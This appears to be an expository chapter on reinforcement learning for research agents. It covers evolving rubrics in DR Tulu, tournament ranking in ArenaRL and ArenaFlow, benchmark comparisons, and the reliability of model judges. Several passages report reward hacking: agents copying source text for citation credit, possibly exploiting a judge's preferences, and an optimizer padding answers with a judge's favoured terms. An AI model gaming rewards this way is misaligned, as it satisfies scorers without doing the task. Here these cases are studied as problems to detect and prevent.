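DR Tulu's method is called Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics. Before training, a program runs a search for each question, and a language model writes an initial set of criteria from the top ten results. These criteria stay in use throughout training.

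In each training step, the agent researches a question eight times and writes a report each time. GPT-4.1 reads all eight reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, then writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria describe faults. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on every criterion, and GRPO uses the scores to update the agent.

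The program then removes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. Such a criterion has no effect on GRPO's advantages, so keeping it would only add judge calls. The program keeps the five remaining criteria with the largest standard deviations. But a large standard deviation can also mean that a criterion is vague and the judge scores it erratically. Other developers avoid separate criteria and rank whole reports against each other.

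The model that writes the rubric has more information than the agent had in any single attempt. Suppose the agent finds a recent change in German tax law in only one of eight attempts at the battery report. GPT-4.1 can add a criterion for mentioning the change, which rewards that attempt. If the criterion is kept, it also applies the next time the question comes up. A model writing criteria from memory might lack this information.

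Search also makes the criteria more specific. Only 22% of criteria written from memory stated a fact the report should contain, compared with 56% of the first search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training. The rest only named a topic to discuss. An agent can satisfy "discusses competitors" by making up a company, but this won't work if the criterion names the three largest suppliers and requires a comparison of their market shares.

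Negative criteria can stop the agent from exploiting another part of the reward. DR Tulu gets credit when its sources support its claims, so it can always get that credit by copying sentences from them word for word. Once GPT-4.1 detects the copying, it can add a criterion that lowers the scores of reports that do it, and GRPO then makes copying less likely. This works only if some of the eight reports don't copy, because the program discards a criterion that lowers every score equally.

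In an experiment with a single question, Shao and colleagues asked the model for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of answering from retrieved documents. Some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey. The fixed rubric only required a mention of the first paper on the technique, so it did not penalize the code. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and such code became less common.

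### Rewards for format, searches and citations

Three smaller rewards supplement the rubric. The format reward gives 0.5 for putting the answer between the right tags, 0.3 for including a citation and 0.2 for making a search. The search reward rises with the number of searches, up to three, regardless of the results.

The citation reward is more demanding. A judge gives a claim with citations a score of 1 if the cited passages fully support it, about 0.67 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does. The average over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% is the share of citations that point to a passage the agent retrieved.

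The developers switched off the citation reward after 650 steps because it had levelled off and the judge calls slowed training. When citation quality fell, they switched it back on for the last 650 steps. In a comparison between steps 650 and 1,300, the model averaged 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it, so the gains in that period came from the rubric. The comparison doesn't cover the first 650 steps.

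### What DR Tulu learned

DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B, which was first trained to imitate about 16,000 example rollouts, most of them by GPT-5. Nearly two-thirds of the examples had long answers. Reinforcement learning then used about 9,000 questions, all requiring long answers. About 5,000 came from Search Arena and OpenScholar's collection of scientific questions, and the other 4,000 came with rubrics from the *Rubrics as Rewards* project.

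Many of these questions come from real users, but they are not typical of what users ask. A language model rated each question on whether it required searching and planning and whether an answer could be judged by clear criteria. Only a tenth of the Search Arena questions passed this filter for the imitation stage. The developers filtered the questions for reinforcement learning in the same way, so DR Tulu practised on the kinds of user questions best suited to rubrics.

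The table compares DR Tulu with two of the earlier agents, plain retrieval and three commercial systems from 2025. HealthBench scores can be negative because some of its criteria describe harmful responses.

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain retrieval | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
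| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 38.0 | 74.3 | 46.3 | 57.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

The paper gives DR Tulu's average after imitation training as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 11 points, about a quarter of which came from better citations on SQAv2.

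Citations also account for most of DR Tulu's 15.6-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch. If the SQAv2 score left them out, the lead would shrink to just under 6 points, which is still a good result for a model about a quarter of Tongyi DeepResearch's size.

DR Tulu's average is slightly higher than that of OpenAI Deep Research, but only because of SQAv2. OpenAI's system is ahead on the other three benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of the commercial scores come from samples of 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. DR Tulu's clearest advantage is its price of about 0.2 cents per SQAv2 question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's system.

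Training took much more compute. The final run took 4,000 steps, or about a million rollouts, four times as many as Search-R1 used. It lasted 70 days on 16 GPUs, about 27,000 GPU hours, and more GPUs wouldn't have made it faster because the search services limited how fast the agent could send queries. The average score had reached 59.6 after 1,000 steps, and the remaining 3,000 steps added another 6 points.

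### How much do changing rubrics add?

Most of the benefit remains when the rubrics stay fixed. Shao and colleagues trained one model with only the initial search-based criteria and another with evolving ones, and the second scored at most 2 points higher. The gap grew during training, as would happen if the new criteria covered behavior the agent had only recently developed. Both models beat one trained with random rewards, an important control given the results of *Spurious Rewards*.

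A shorter experiment compared three kinds of fixed rubric, starting from a model that averaged 54.7. After 500 steps, the model trained with one general rubric for all questions averaged 54.8. Criteria written from memory for each question gave 55.6, and search-based criteria gave 56.7. Search-based criteria raised the SQAv2 score from 73.4 to 82.8, but the other three scores fell on net, changing by +0.4, −1.7 and −0.1. All the training questions were scientific, so the results are weak evidence about reports in other fields.

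### Training and testing with the same kind of score

DR Tulu trains on scores that model judges assign using rubrics, and the benchmarks also rely on model judges and written criteria. A model could raise both its training and benchmark scores by learning what the judges score highly, without writing more useful reports.

There is some evidence of this problem. A model that skipped the imitation stage earned a higher training reward than one that went through it, but scored far lower on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that it may have learned to exploit the training judge's preferences. Within a single run, though, a higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores.

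Three of the benchmarks use different judges from the one used in training. ResearchQA uses the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, yet DR Tulu gained less there than on SQAv2 or HealthBench. If the model had mainly learned to exploit quirks in that judge's scoring, its gain on ResearchQA should have been unusually large.

The agent doesn't need a judge stronger than itself, either. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the agent averaged 58.3, only 1.3 points less than with the GPT models. The reward therefore probably didn't work mainly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

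Questions with known answers are a better test because a pleasing style does not raise the score. DR Tulu's average score on three sets of such questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3 during reinforcement learning, although it trained only on questions with long answers. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, whose questions require following links through websites. The agent had evidently become somewhat better at finding information as well as at writing reports.

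DR Tulu nearly tied with commercial systems on the four benchmarks, but it did less well against them on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, for which medical experts had already established the key facts. Although it did much better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools, the systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the experts' facts. The benchmark results therefore probably overstate how well it compares with commercial systems, at least in this field.

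### Three other sources of criteria

Three projects from 2026 use rubrics from different sources. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write separate criteria for each stage of the research. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence first and writes both the question and the criteria from it. DR-Rubric (Mei and colleagues, 2026) has a research agent investigate each question before anyone writes criteria for it.

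All three projects started from Qwen3-8B, like DR Tulu, and tested their agents on ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning. The DR-Rubric scores are for the version in which GPT-5 wrote the criteria.

| System | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after | DeepResearchBench, before | DeepResearchBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 68.5 | 75.7 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
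| RubricEM | 71.8 | 74.5 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| DeepRubric | 64.8 | 75.2 | 38.0 | 43.6 |
| DR-Rubric | 69.9 | 73.7 | 39.4 | 43.0 |

The final scores are within 2 points of each other on ResearchQA and within 5 on DeepResearchBench, so having criteria for each question may matter more than exactly where the criteria come from. The comparison is rough because the projects used different search tools and because about a third of DR-Rubric's training questions came from ResearchQA, though not from its test set.

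**RubricEM** divides each rollout into planning, research, review and answering. DR Tulu gives the whole rollout one advantage, whereas RubricEM calculates a return for each stage k,

G_k = R_k + Σ λ_kj · R_j, summed over the later stages j

where R is the judge's score for a stage and λ_kj sets how much credit stage k gets for a later stage j. The method then compares each stage with the same stage in other rollouts for that question. The model also learns to write advice based on its finished attempts, and the best advice goes into a memory that it can consult in later training attempts.

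Reinforcement learning raised RubricEM's average from 49.2 to 55.5 on four benchmarks, which include ResearchRubrics in place of SQAv2. Li and colleagues compare this with 53.6 for DR Tulu, but that score is from a checkpoint at 1,900 steps. On the three benchmarks that both papers used, the final DR Tulu averages 58.0 and RubricEM 57.2. RubricEM also started with an advantage, since the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 37.0 on these benchmarks in RubricEM's set-up and 23.5 in DR Tulu's.

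In a fairer test, several runs started from the same RubricEM checkpoint, used the same search tools, and trained for 600 steps each. The stage scores and the training in giving advice each produced better results than DR Tulu's reward, and combining them worked best. Each evaluation used only 100 questions per benchmark, but this test is much better evidence for the method than the comparison of finished systems.

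**DeepRubric** works backwards, as REDSearcher does for short answers. It starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into smaller and smaller questions, each with supporting documents. A language model turns the smallest questions into criteria and combines them into one research question. This process guarantees that the rubric fits the question, but the question comes from the documents rather than from a user.

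DeepRubric used fixed criteria and averaged 68.3 on SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench after 750 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. DR Tulu had reached 68.2 after 9,700 GPU hours, and its final version averages 69.8. GPU hours exaggerate the difference because DR Tulu had to wait for live search services, while DeepRubric searched local copies. The number of rollouts is a fairer comparison. DeepRubric needed about 72,000, compared with 486,000 for the 1,900-step DR Tulu.

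Zhu and colleagues also kept the questions the same and changed only the source of the criteria. After 75 steps, the model averaged 67.1 with the original criteria, 64.8 with criteria written from memory and 63.3 with search-based ones. The original criteria had an advantage because the questions came from the same evidence. Search-based criteria did worse than memory-based ones, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. Neither difference is large, so the value of a single preliminary search remains uncertain.

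Zhu and colleagues then tested whether rubrics can detect false statements. They took 750 reports by their own model and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. DeepRubric's criteria gave the original the higher score in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for search-based criteria. A rubric can detect an error only if one of its criteria covers that fact. The model had trained on DeepRubric's rubrics, so its reports probably contained the sort of facts they check. Even so, about one in sixteen altered reports scored at least as high as the original under DeepRubric's criteria.

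**DR-Rubric** uses far less training data. For each question, the research agent makes up to ten searches for facts a good answer needs and mistakes it should avoid. A model turns this evidence into equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the share that the response satisfies. Training with 1,000 questions and about 20,000 rollouts produced the scores in the table. Training with the rubrics that came with the questions, many of them written by experts, gave almost the same scores (73.2 on ResearchQA and 42.6 on DeepResearchBench), so GPT-5's criteria were about as useful for training.

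Mei and colleagues also let the model being trained do the research and write its own criteria. After three rounds, the 8B model scored 72.4 on ResearchQA, 2.5 points above its starting score, but its DeepResearchBench score had hardly changed. When they continued with a 30B model to see how long this could last, its average on research and search tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth. Each round had trained the next rubric writer on an already distorted reward. The share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 rose from about 5% to nearly 20% a round before the collapse, which was the first sign of trouble.

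## ArenaRL: ranking travel plans and reports instead of scoring them

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of requests that the agent at Amap, which HERE Technologies (2025) describes as China's leading navigation provider, has to handle. One is for a quiet bar on the Shanghai riverfront for a date, with a terrace and open after 10 pm. The other is for a cheap way to get from Beijing to Tianjin by 22:00, with few transfers because the user has heavy luggage. As with the trip to Lisbon, a program can check only part of the answer. The developers, most of whom work at Amap or elsewhere in its parent company Alibaba, therefore have a model judge compare the agent's plans with each other. They then reward the agent according to the ranking.

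### When scores crowd together

DR Tulu's judge scored each report separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate scores become less useful as an agent improves, because its rollouts become more alike and the judge scores nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge can also give the same rollout a different score each time. When the researchers repeatedly scored every rollout for one training request, the scores for the same rollout varied about as much as the scores for different rollouts, so the highest-scoring plan could have come first by chance.

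GRPO hides this problem because it magnifies small differences, as it did with the Sokoban rollouts. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, as do scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A difference of a hundredth, which might disappear if the plans were scored again, counts as much as the difference between a bad plan and a good one.

Other teams have had similar problems. *QUEST* (2026), which describes a research agent, had a judge mark each rubric criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half of the scores were close to the maximum. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with a known true reward. The stronger of two judges tied half of the pairs when it scored each item separately, but only 2.7% when it ranked the items as a group. Both judges were also more accurate when comparing than when scoring, although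 neither was very accurate.

Comparisons can also produce nearly identical rewards. After scoring failed, *QUEST* had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model. The agent lost nearly every time, so almost all the rewards were 0. ArenaRL avoids this by comparing the agent's rollouts only with each other.

### How the tournament works

For each request, the model generates one rollout greedily, always picking the most probable next token, and samples the others with some randomness so that they differ. The judge first compares each sampled rollout with the greedy one, and the resulting scores determine the seeding.

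The judge reads two rollouts together and scores both. It reads each pair in both orders, and the program adds up each rollout's scores to cancel any position bias. Suppose the judge would give plan A 7.1 and plan B 7.2, but adds half a point to whichever comes first. A wins 7.6 to 7.2 when A comes first, and B wins 7.7 to 7.1 when B comes first. Each plan gets the extra half point once, so B wins overall, 14.9 to 14.7.

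The seeded rollouts then enter a knockout bracket, in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second-lowest, and so on. If the seeding is right, the two best rollouts can meet only in the final. Without seeding, they might meet in the first round, and the loser would finish in the bottom half.

A rollout ranks higher the later it is eliminated. Rollouts eliminated in the same round are ordered by their total scores from all their comparisons. With eight rollouts, match results alone therefore determine only first and second place, and the judge's scores decide the order of third and fourth place and of the bottom four.

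A rollout's reward depends only on its rank, counting from 0 for the winner among N rollouts:

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

For eight rollouts, the rewards fall from 1 to 0 in steps of 1/7. GRPO's usual calculation turns them into advantages of about 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 for the top half, and the negatives of these values for the bottom half.

Seeding eight rollouts takes seven comparisons. The bracket takes another seven, because each match eliminates one rollout. The total is 14, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. With 16 rollouts, the total is 30 instead of 120.

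### Open-Travel and the choice of tournament

Zhang and colleagues built two benchmarks, Open-Travel and Open-DeepResearch, each with its own training data. Open-Travel has 250 test requests in Chinese, 50 for each of five tasks: planning routes with several stops, planning one-day trips, planning multi-day trips, comparing transport options, and finding places nearby. Open-DeepResearch has 100 requests for reports, research plans and explanations of complex subjects.

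The travel agent can search for places and plan routes with Amap's real services, but its flights and train tickets are invented by a language model instructed to keep the times and prices plausible. Two rollouts for the same journey could therefore contain different fares, and the invented tickets can't be booked.

In the tests, two judges compare the agent's rollout with one from a strong commercial model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the agent wins, excluding ties, so 50% means it is level with the commercial model. The table shows how an 8B model did on Open-Travel after training with different kinds of tournament, using eight rollouts per request. The model started this training with a win rate of 16.4%, having already been trained to imitate rollouts by commercial models.

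| Tournament | Comparisons for 8 rollouts | Average win rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the greedy rollout only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records) | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination (out after two defeats) | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded bracket came within 0.4 points of comparing all pairs, or one request in 250, which is good evidence that making fewer comparisons loses little. The evidence that the bracket beats simpler formats is weaker. Its lead over seeding alone comes entirely from the task of finding nearby places, where it scored 69.9% against 41.3%. On the other four tasks, its average was slightly lower, at 23.2% against 24.4%.

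The number of rollouts per request affected the win rate more than the format did. The win rate rose from 20.8% with two rollouts to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Larger groups give the agent more chances to produce an unusually good plan, but they use more compute.

### Main results

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8B model with GRPO and with ArenaRL. ArenaRL used 16 rollouts per travel request and eight per research request. The research agent often ran out of context before finishing. Its win rate counts only valid reports, while the last column of the table counts every invalid report as a loss.

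| Training | Open-Travel win rate | Open-DeepResearch win rate | Valid reports | Research win rate with invalid reports as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 5 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 4 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 64 |

GRPO's 25.2% win rate is based on only 17 reports, which may have been for easier requests. That rate is higher than after the imitation stage, but if unfinished reports count as losses, GRPO made the agent slightly worse. ArenaRL's lead over GRPO then grows from 39 points to about 60, and much of that lead comes from finishing more reports.

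Tightly clustered scores are a poor explanation for the GRPO agent's failure to finish reports. After the imitation stage, 32% of reports were valid. If every request had that success rate, about 95% of groups of eight would contain both finished and unfinished reports, and any judge that gives a missing report a low score would clearly separate the two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate scores are prone to spurious advantages such as a preference for length, which could push the agent toward rollouts that don't fit into its context. Whatever the cause, a better baseline might have avoided this problem.

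ArenaRL's lead was much smaller on writing tasks, which need no tools. It averaged 80.3 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for imitation alone.

Comparing plans rewards the better one, even if neither does what the user asked. A highly ranked kind of plan can therefore still fail a simple check, as one of the paper's samples does. The user asked for a two-day hike near Chengdu for two people, with a budget of 600 yuan each. The ArenaRL agent looked up the sights one by one and planned a route between them, whereas the agent trained only by imitation sent the hikers back to the city overnight. But ArenaRL's cost estimate was 460 to 610 yuan, the upper end of which exceeds the budget, and its second day returned to the same valley, village and lake as the first.

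### What did the judge see?

The judges used with GRPO and ArenaRL differed in two ways. GRPO's judge scored each rollout separately and read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge compared rollouts and also read the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

For travel requests, the judge's instructions give the search process 60% of the score and the answer 40%. For research, each counts for half. The travel weighting can make the rollout with the worse plan win, although the user sees only the plan. If one rollout gets 6 for its searches and 8 for its plan, and another gets 8 and 6, their totals are 6.8 and 7.2.

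The test judges also assess the search process, which ArenaRL's training covered and GRPO's didn't. This difference explains only part of the gap, because ArenaRL also scored higher on the four research criteria that concern the report itself, such as accuracy and depth, averaging 57.9% to GRPO's 21.3%. On the three criteria that concern planning and searching, ArenaRL averaged 72.9% and GRPO 30.4%.

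In *ArenaFlow*, a later paper, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effects of the two changes. They tested Pref-GRPO, which compares all pairs of rollouts but shows the judge only the answers. After the same imitation stage, Pref-GRPO scored 32.2% on Open-Travel and 47.3% on Open-DeepResearch, where 96% of its reports were valid. Comparing answers was therefore enough to gain 16 of the 25 points by which ArenaRL leads GRPO on travel, and 22 of the 39 on research. The rest probably comes mostly from judging the searches, though Pref-GRPO also differs from ArenaRL in rewarding a rollout's share of wins instead of its place in a bracket.

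### One judge for training and testing

Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, produced all the verdicts in training. In the tests, it produced half and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the other half. As with DR Tulu, higher scores could therefore partly reflect the judge's biases.

Results from the follow-up suggest that the agent's score doesn't come mainly from learning one judge's preferences. The researchers trained an agent with their new method using GPT-5 as the judge, which was not used in the tests. It scored 56.8% on travel, compared with 55.4% when Qwen3-Max was the training judge. If the agent had mostly learned one judge's preferences, changing the judge should have lowered its score. Different judges may still share a preference, for example for detailed answers.

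ArenaRL also reports results on DeepResearchBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro judges only the finished report. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. This is the same order as on Open-DeepResearch. ArenaRL's lead over GRPO is only 9 points, but the scales differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. The DeepResearchBench scores are better evidence than the Open-DeepResearch win rates, because neither the judge nor the questions came from ArenaRL's training.

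People agreed with the model judges' verdicts 73.9% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that ArenaRL's gains don't come from overfitting to a judge. The figure is respectable, since experts and users agreed only 68% of the time in Search Arena. But it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are random or come from the judges consistently preferring something that people don't. Random disagreements would make a real difference between two agents harder to see, so the results may even understate ArenaRL's lead, whereas training can exploit a consistent preference.

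### When the rollouts are equally good

Ranking separates plans even when they are equally good. If eight plans were identical, scoring them separately would ideally give them all the same score, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. ArenaRL would still give one plan an advantage of 1.53 and another −1.53. In the published pseudocode, the second rollout in a match wins if the scores are equal, so the lower seed advances from a first-round tie.

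Ranking therefore applies the amplification in the example with 0.84 and 0.86 to every group instead of removing it. The method works only if comparisons pick the better rollout more reliably than separate scores do. Random mistakes should largely cancel over many requests, but a consistent bias won't. If the judge slightly prefers longer plans, length could decide the ranking whenever the plans are otherwise equal, and the agent would learn to write longer plans as quickly as better ones.

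A constant spread of rewards also removes two signs of trouble. The average reward in every group is 0.5, so it can't show whether the agent is improving. The spread, which fell before some collapses in *RAGEN*, never changes either. Developers have to rely on separate tests.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) avoids forcing a full ranking by giving a preference reward only to a set of "active" rollouts. It splits each group into separate pairs and has a judge compare each pair in both orders.

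### How much ranking helps in other tests

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared scoring and ranking more fairly. They trained a 7B research agent on DR Tulu's questions, keeping the judge, data and number of steps the same and changing only how the judge's verdicts became rewards. The table shows scores on DeepResearchBench, where the untrained model scored 32.1.

| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
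|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best of ten settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |

GDPO normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them, so the other criteria don't hide differences between reports on any one criterion. By the end of training, it did as well as comparing all pairs. Much of ranking's advantage over ordinary GRPO may therefore be achievable without any comparisons.

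The best tournament finished 4.4 points ahead of GDPO, but the average tournament was only about one point ahead. The settings differed in match size, number of winners and number of times the tournament was repeated, and more repeats didn't reliably help. One setting had the lowest score of all ten after 600 steps (41.2) and the highest after 1,100 (55.1). With swings this large, the best of ten results is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from one run.

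Yang and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Rufus-Air's developers did. With scores for each criterion, it ended at 37.5, below ordinary GRPO. Leaving out the division weakens the signal from real differences as well as from noise, so the agent may have learned more slowly.

*RankBuffer* (2026) tested writing and general requests without tools and found a similar advantage for ranking. Its 8B model averaged 57.3 over four benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the best method based on separate scores and 35.0 before training. Separate scores alone therefore produced more than 18 of the 22 points gained. The same model served as judge in training and testing, which could inflate all of these gains.

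Both experiments support Zhang and colleagues' argument that comparisons make better rewards than separate scores. Scoring seemed to stop the agent from improving on Open-Travel, but the experiments don't support the idea that it does so in general. DR Tulu also improved by learning from scores.

Ranking requires more judge calls than scoring. For eight requests with 16 rollouts each, *ArenaFlow* lists 128 calls for GRPO, 240 for ArenaRL and 960 for comparing all pairs. ArenaRL used about five times as many judge tokens as GRPO, partly because its judge read whole rollouts. *RankBuffer* reduces the number of calls by keeping a sorted list of earlier responses to each request. The judge places each new response on this list in one call, and compares new responses with each other only if they land in the same gap. This method used less than half as many judge tokens as the best competing ranking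 method, with almost the same results.

### Amap's own figures

Zhang and colleagues also tested ArenaRL on requests from Amap's business. They report that the "core business metric" for open-ended travel planning rose from 69% to 80%.

The sources differ on how much ArenaRL improved place search. The paper reports a "75% to 83% gain in search accuracy", and the announcement by Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba laboratory that developed ArenaRL with Amap, also describes an improvement "by 75% to 83%". A condensed version of Amap Tech's *How ArenaRL Enables Open‑World Travel Agents to Learn via Comparative Reinforcement Learning* reports that the metric rose from 75 to 83, a gain of 8 points, which is more plausible.

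The condensed article attributes both results to A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users. If that's correct, the results could be the best evidence for ArenaRL, because users' behavior doesn't depend on a model judge. But the paper mentions only experiments on business data, which could mean stored requests. The developers haven't disclosed what the core metric measures, so an 11-point rise could mean that more users followed the agent's plans or that a judge approved more of them. They also haven't disclosed how many requests they tested or how the earlier agent was trained.

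Place search also has explicit measures of success, so the developers could have rewarded the agent with an ordinary check. Without a comparison against such a check, the 8 points don't show that ranking is the better way to train the agent.

### ArenaFlow: crediting steps and saving advice

ArenaRL gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, as GRPO does. *ArenaFlow*, which appeared in September 2026, keeps the tournament but has the judge do more with each comparison. The judge also names the steps that decided the match, such as a search that resolved a conflict between two requirements. These steps then receive extra credit:

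step advantage = A + max(A, 0) × g

A is the rollout's advantage from the tournament. The credit g lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for steps that decided later rounds, where the opponents were stronger. In the winning rollout of a group of 16, the advantage of the most important step can double from about 1.6 to 3.3. Rollouts in the bottom half get no extra credit.

The judge also writes advice that could help with other requests. One piece of advice for scenic drives is to look up each sight by its full official name, check whether the ticket covers the cable car, and add up all the costs before claiming that a plan fits the budget. The program stores this advice and adds the three most suitable pieces to the agent's instructions for each new request. It stops using advice that has come up at least five times without proving useful.

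With both additions, an 8B model reached 55.4% on Open-Travel and 69.1% on Open-DeepResearch, while ArenaRL scored 35.9% and 54.7%. Neither method had an imitation stage in this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 35.5% on travel and 77.5% on research without training for these benchmarks.

Most of the improvement on travel depends on the stored advice. The score fell to 41.2% without it and to 48.6% without the extra credit for steps. Qwen3-Max, which writes the advice, is much larger than the agent, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model's instructions rather than from better use of the rankings. Qwen3-Max also picks the winners, so its advice may reflect its own preferences as well as good planning.

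*ArenaFlow*'s agent also outscored ArenaRL's on DeepResearchBench, 43.2 to 37.6. DR Tulu had scored slightly higher (45.4), but it used about a million rollouts and *ArenaFlow* used about 15,000. DR Tulu and *ArenaFlow* also used different questions and search tools, and only DR Tulu had an imitation stage.

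## How far rewards without a reference answer can be trusted

DR Tulu and ArenaRL both depend on a model judge to score or compare answers, so the agent can learn to benefit from any mistake the judge makes consistently.

### How often judges agree with people

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories of code, it gave the same score as senior engineers on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54 directories, the same judge matched the stored scores on only 28 (51.9%). If it kept its 12 earlier matches, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

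Overfitting to a small sample probably explains much of the drop, but the source of the labels changed too. The engineers had scored only 15 directories. Another model labelled the other 39, after Wahi's team had adjusted it until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Part of the drop may therefore be disagreement between the judge and that model, and the result doesn't show how often the judge would agree with people about new code.

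Wahi's team rewrote the judge's rubric four times, but agreement never rose above the original 46.3%. It reached 51.9% only when they made the judge write its reasons before its score. A judge that gives the score first may write reasons to fit it. But the gain over the original is only three directories out of 54, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

The direction of the errors matters more for training. The judge gave a robustness score of 4 to a program that never released memory and would eventually crash, while the human expert gave it 1. It also praised code as "defensive" when that code silently discarded every error. In these cases, the judge missed faults in tidy code that appear only when the program runs, so a model trained on its scores could learn to write tidy code without avoiding such faults.

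Judging research plans seems to be harder still. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the best model may be little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

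The 77% is a favourable figure. Before discussing the proposals with each other, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgments they felt strongly about, and on 77% when Baig and colleagues also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

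A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* seemed to have only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model apparently couldn't search the web. More time or better tools might raise both scores. The best model also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals written for different prompts, but this matters little for reinforcement learning because GRPO and ArenaRL always compare answers to the same request.

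Search reports are only partly like these tasks. A judge can compare a claim with the passage it cites, which is much narrower than predicting whether research will be useful. When judging whether reasoning fitted the retrieved passages, the judge in VERITAS agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples. ArenaRL's judges agreed with people about 74% of the time on whole rollouts. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a judge is more reliable on single claims than on overall quality. In the report on German home batteries, a judge could probably check the market figures fairly well, but judging whether the company should enter the market would be closer to the tasks in *TASTE*.

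### What training does to an accurate judge

A judge that scores ordinary answers accurately can still fail during training, because training changes which answers it sees. Suppose one rollout in 100 contains an impressive but empty phrase that always earns a reward of 1. The judge scores all other answers correctly, and a fifth of those deserve the reward. In a test on ordinary answers, the judge would be 99% accurate.

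Answers containing the phrase get a higher reward than the average answer, so each update makes the phrase more common. The table shows what happens if every update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.1, though real updates wouldn't be this regular.

| Updates | Answers with the phrase | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 99% |
| 50 | 54% | 0.63 | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.99 | 1% |

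The judge is the same throughout. Its rare mistake has become the agent's usual answer, and the reward curve looks like a success.

Wahi's team saw a similar result with an optimizer that rewrote an agent's instructions instead of training its weights. One of their judges compared the agent's explanations of faulty contract clauses with a human reviewer's. The optimizer added an opening full of the terms this judge favoured, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faults.

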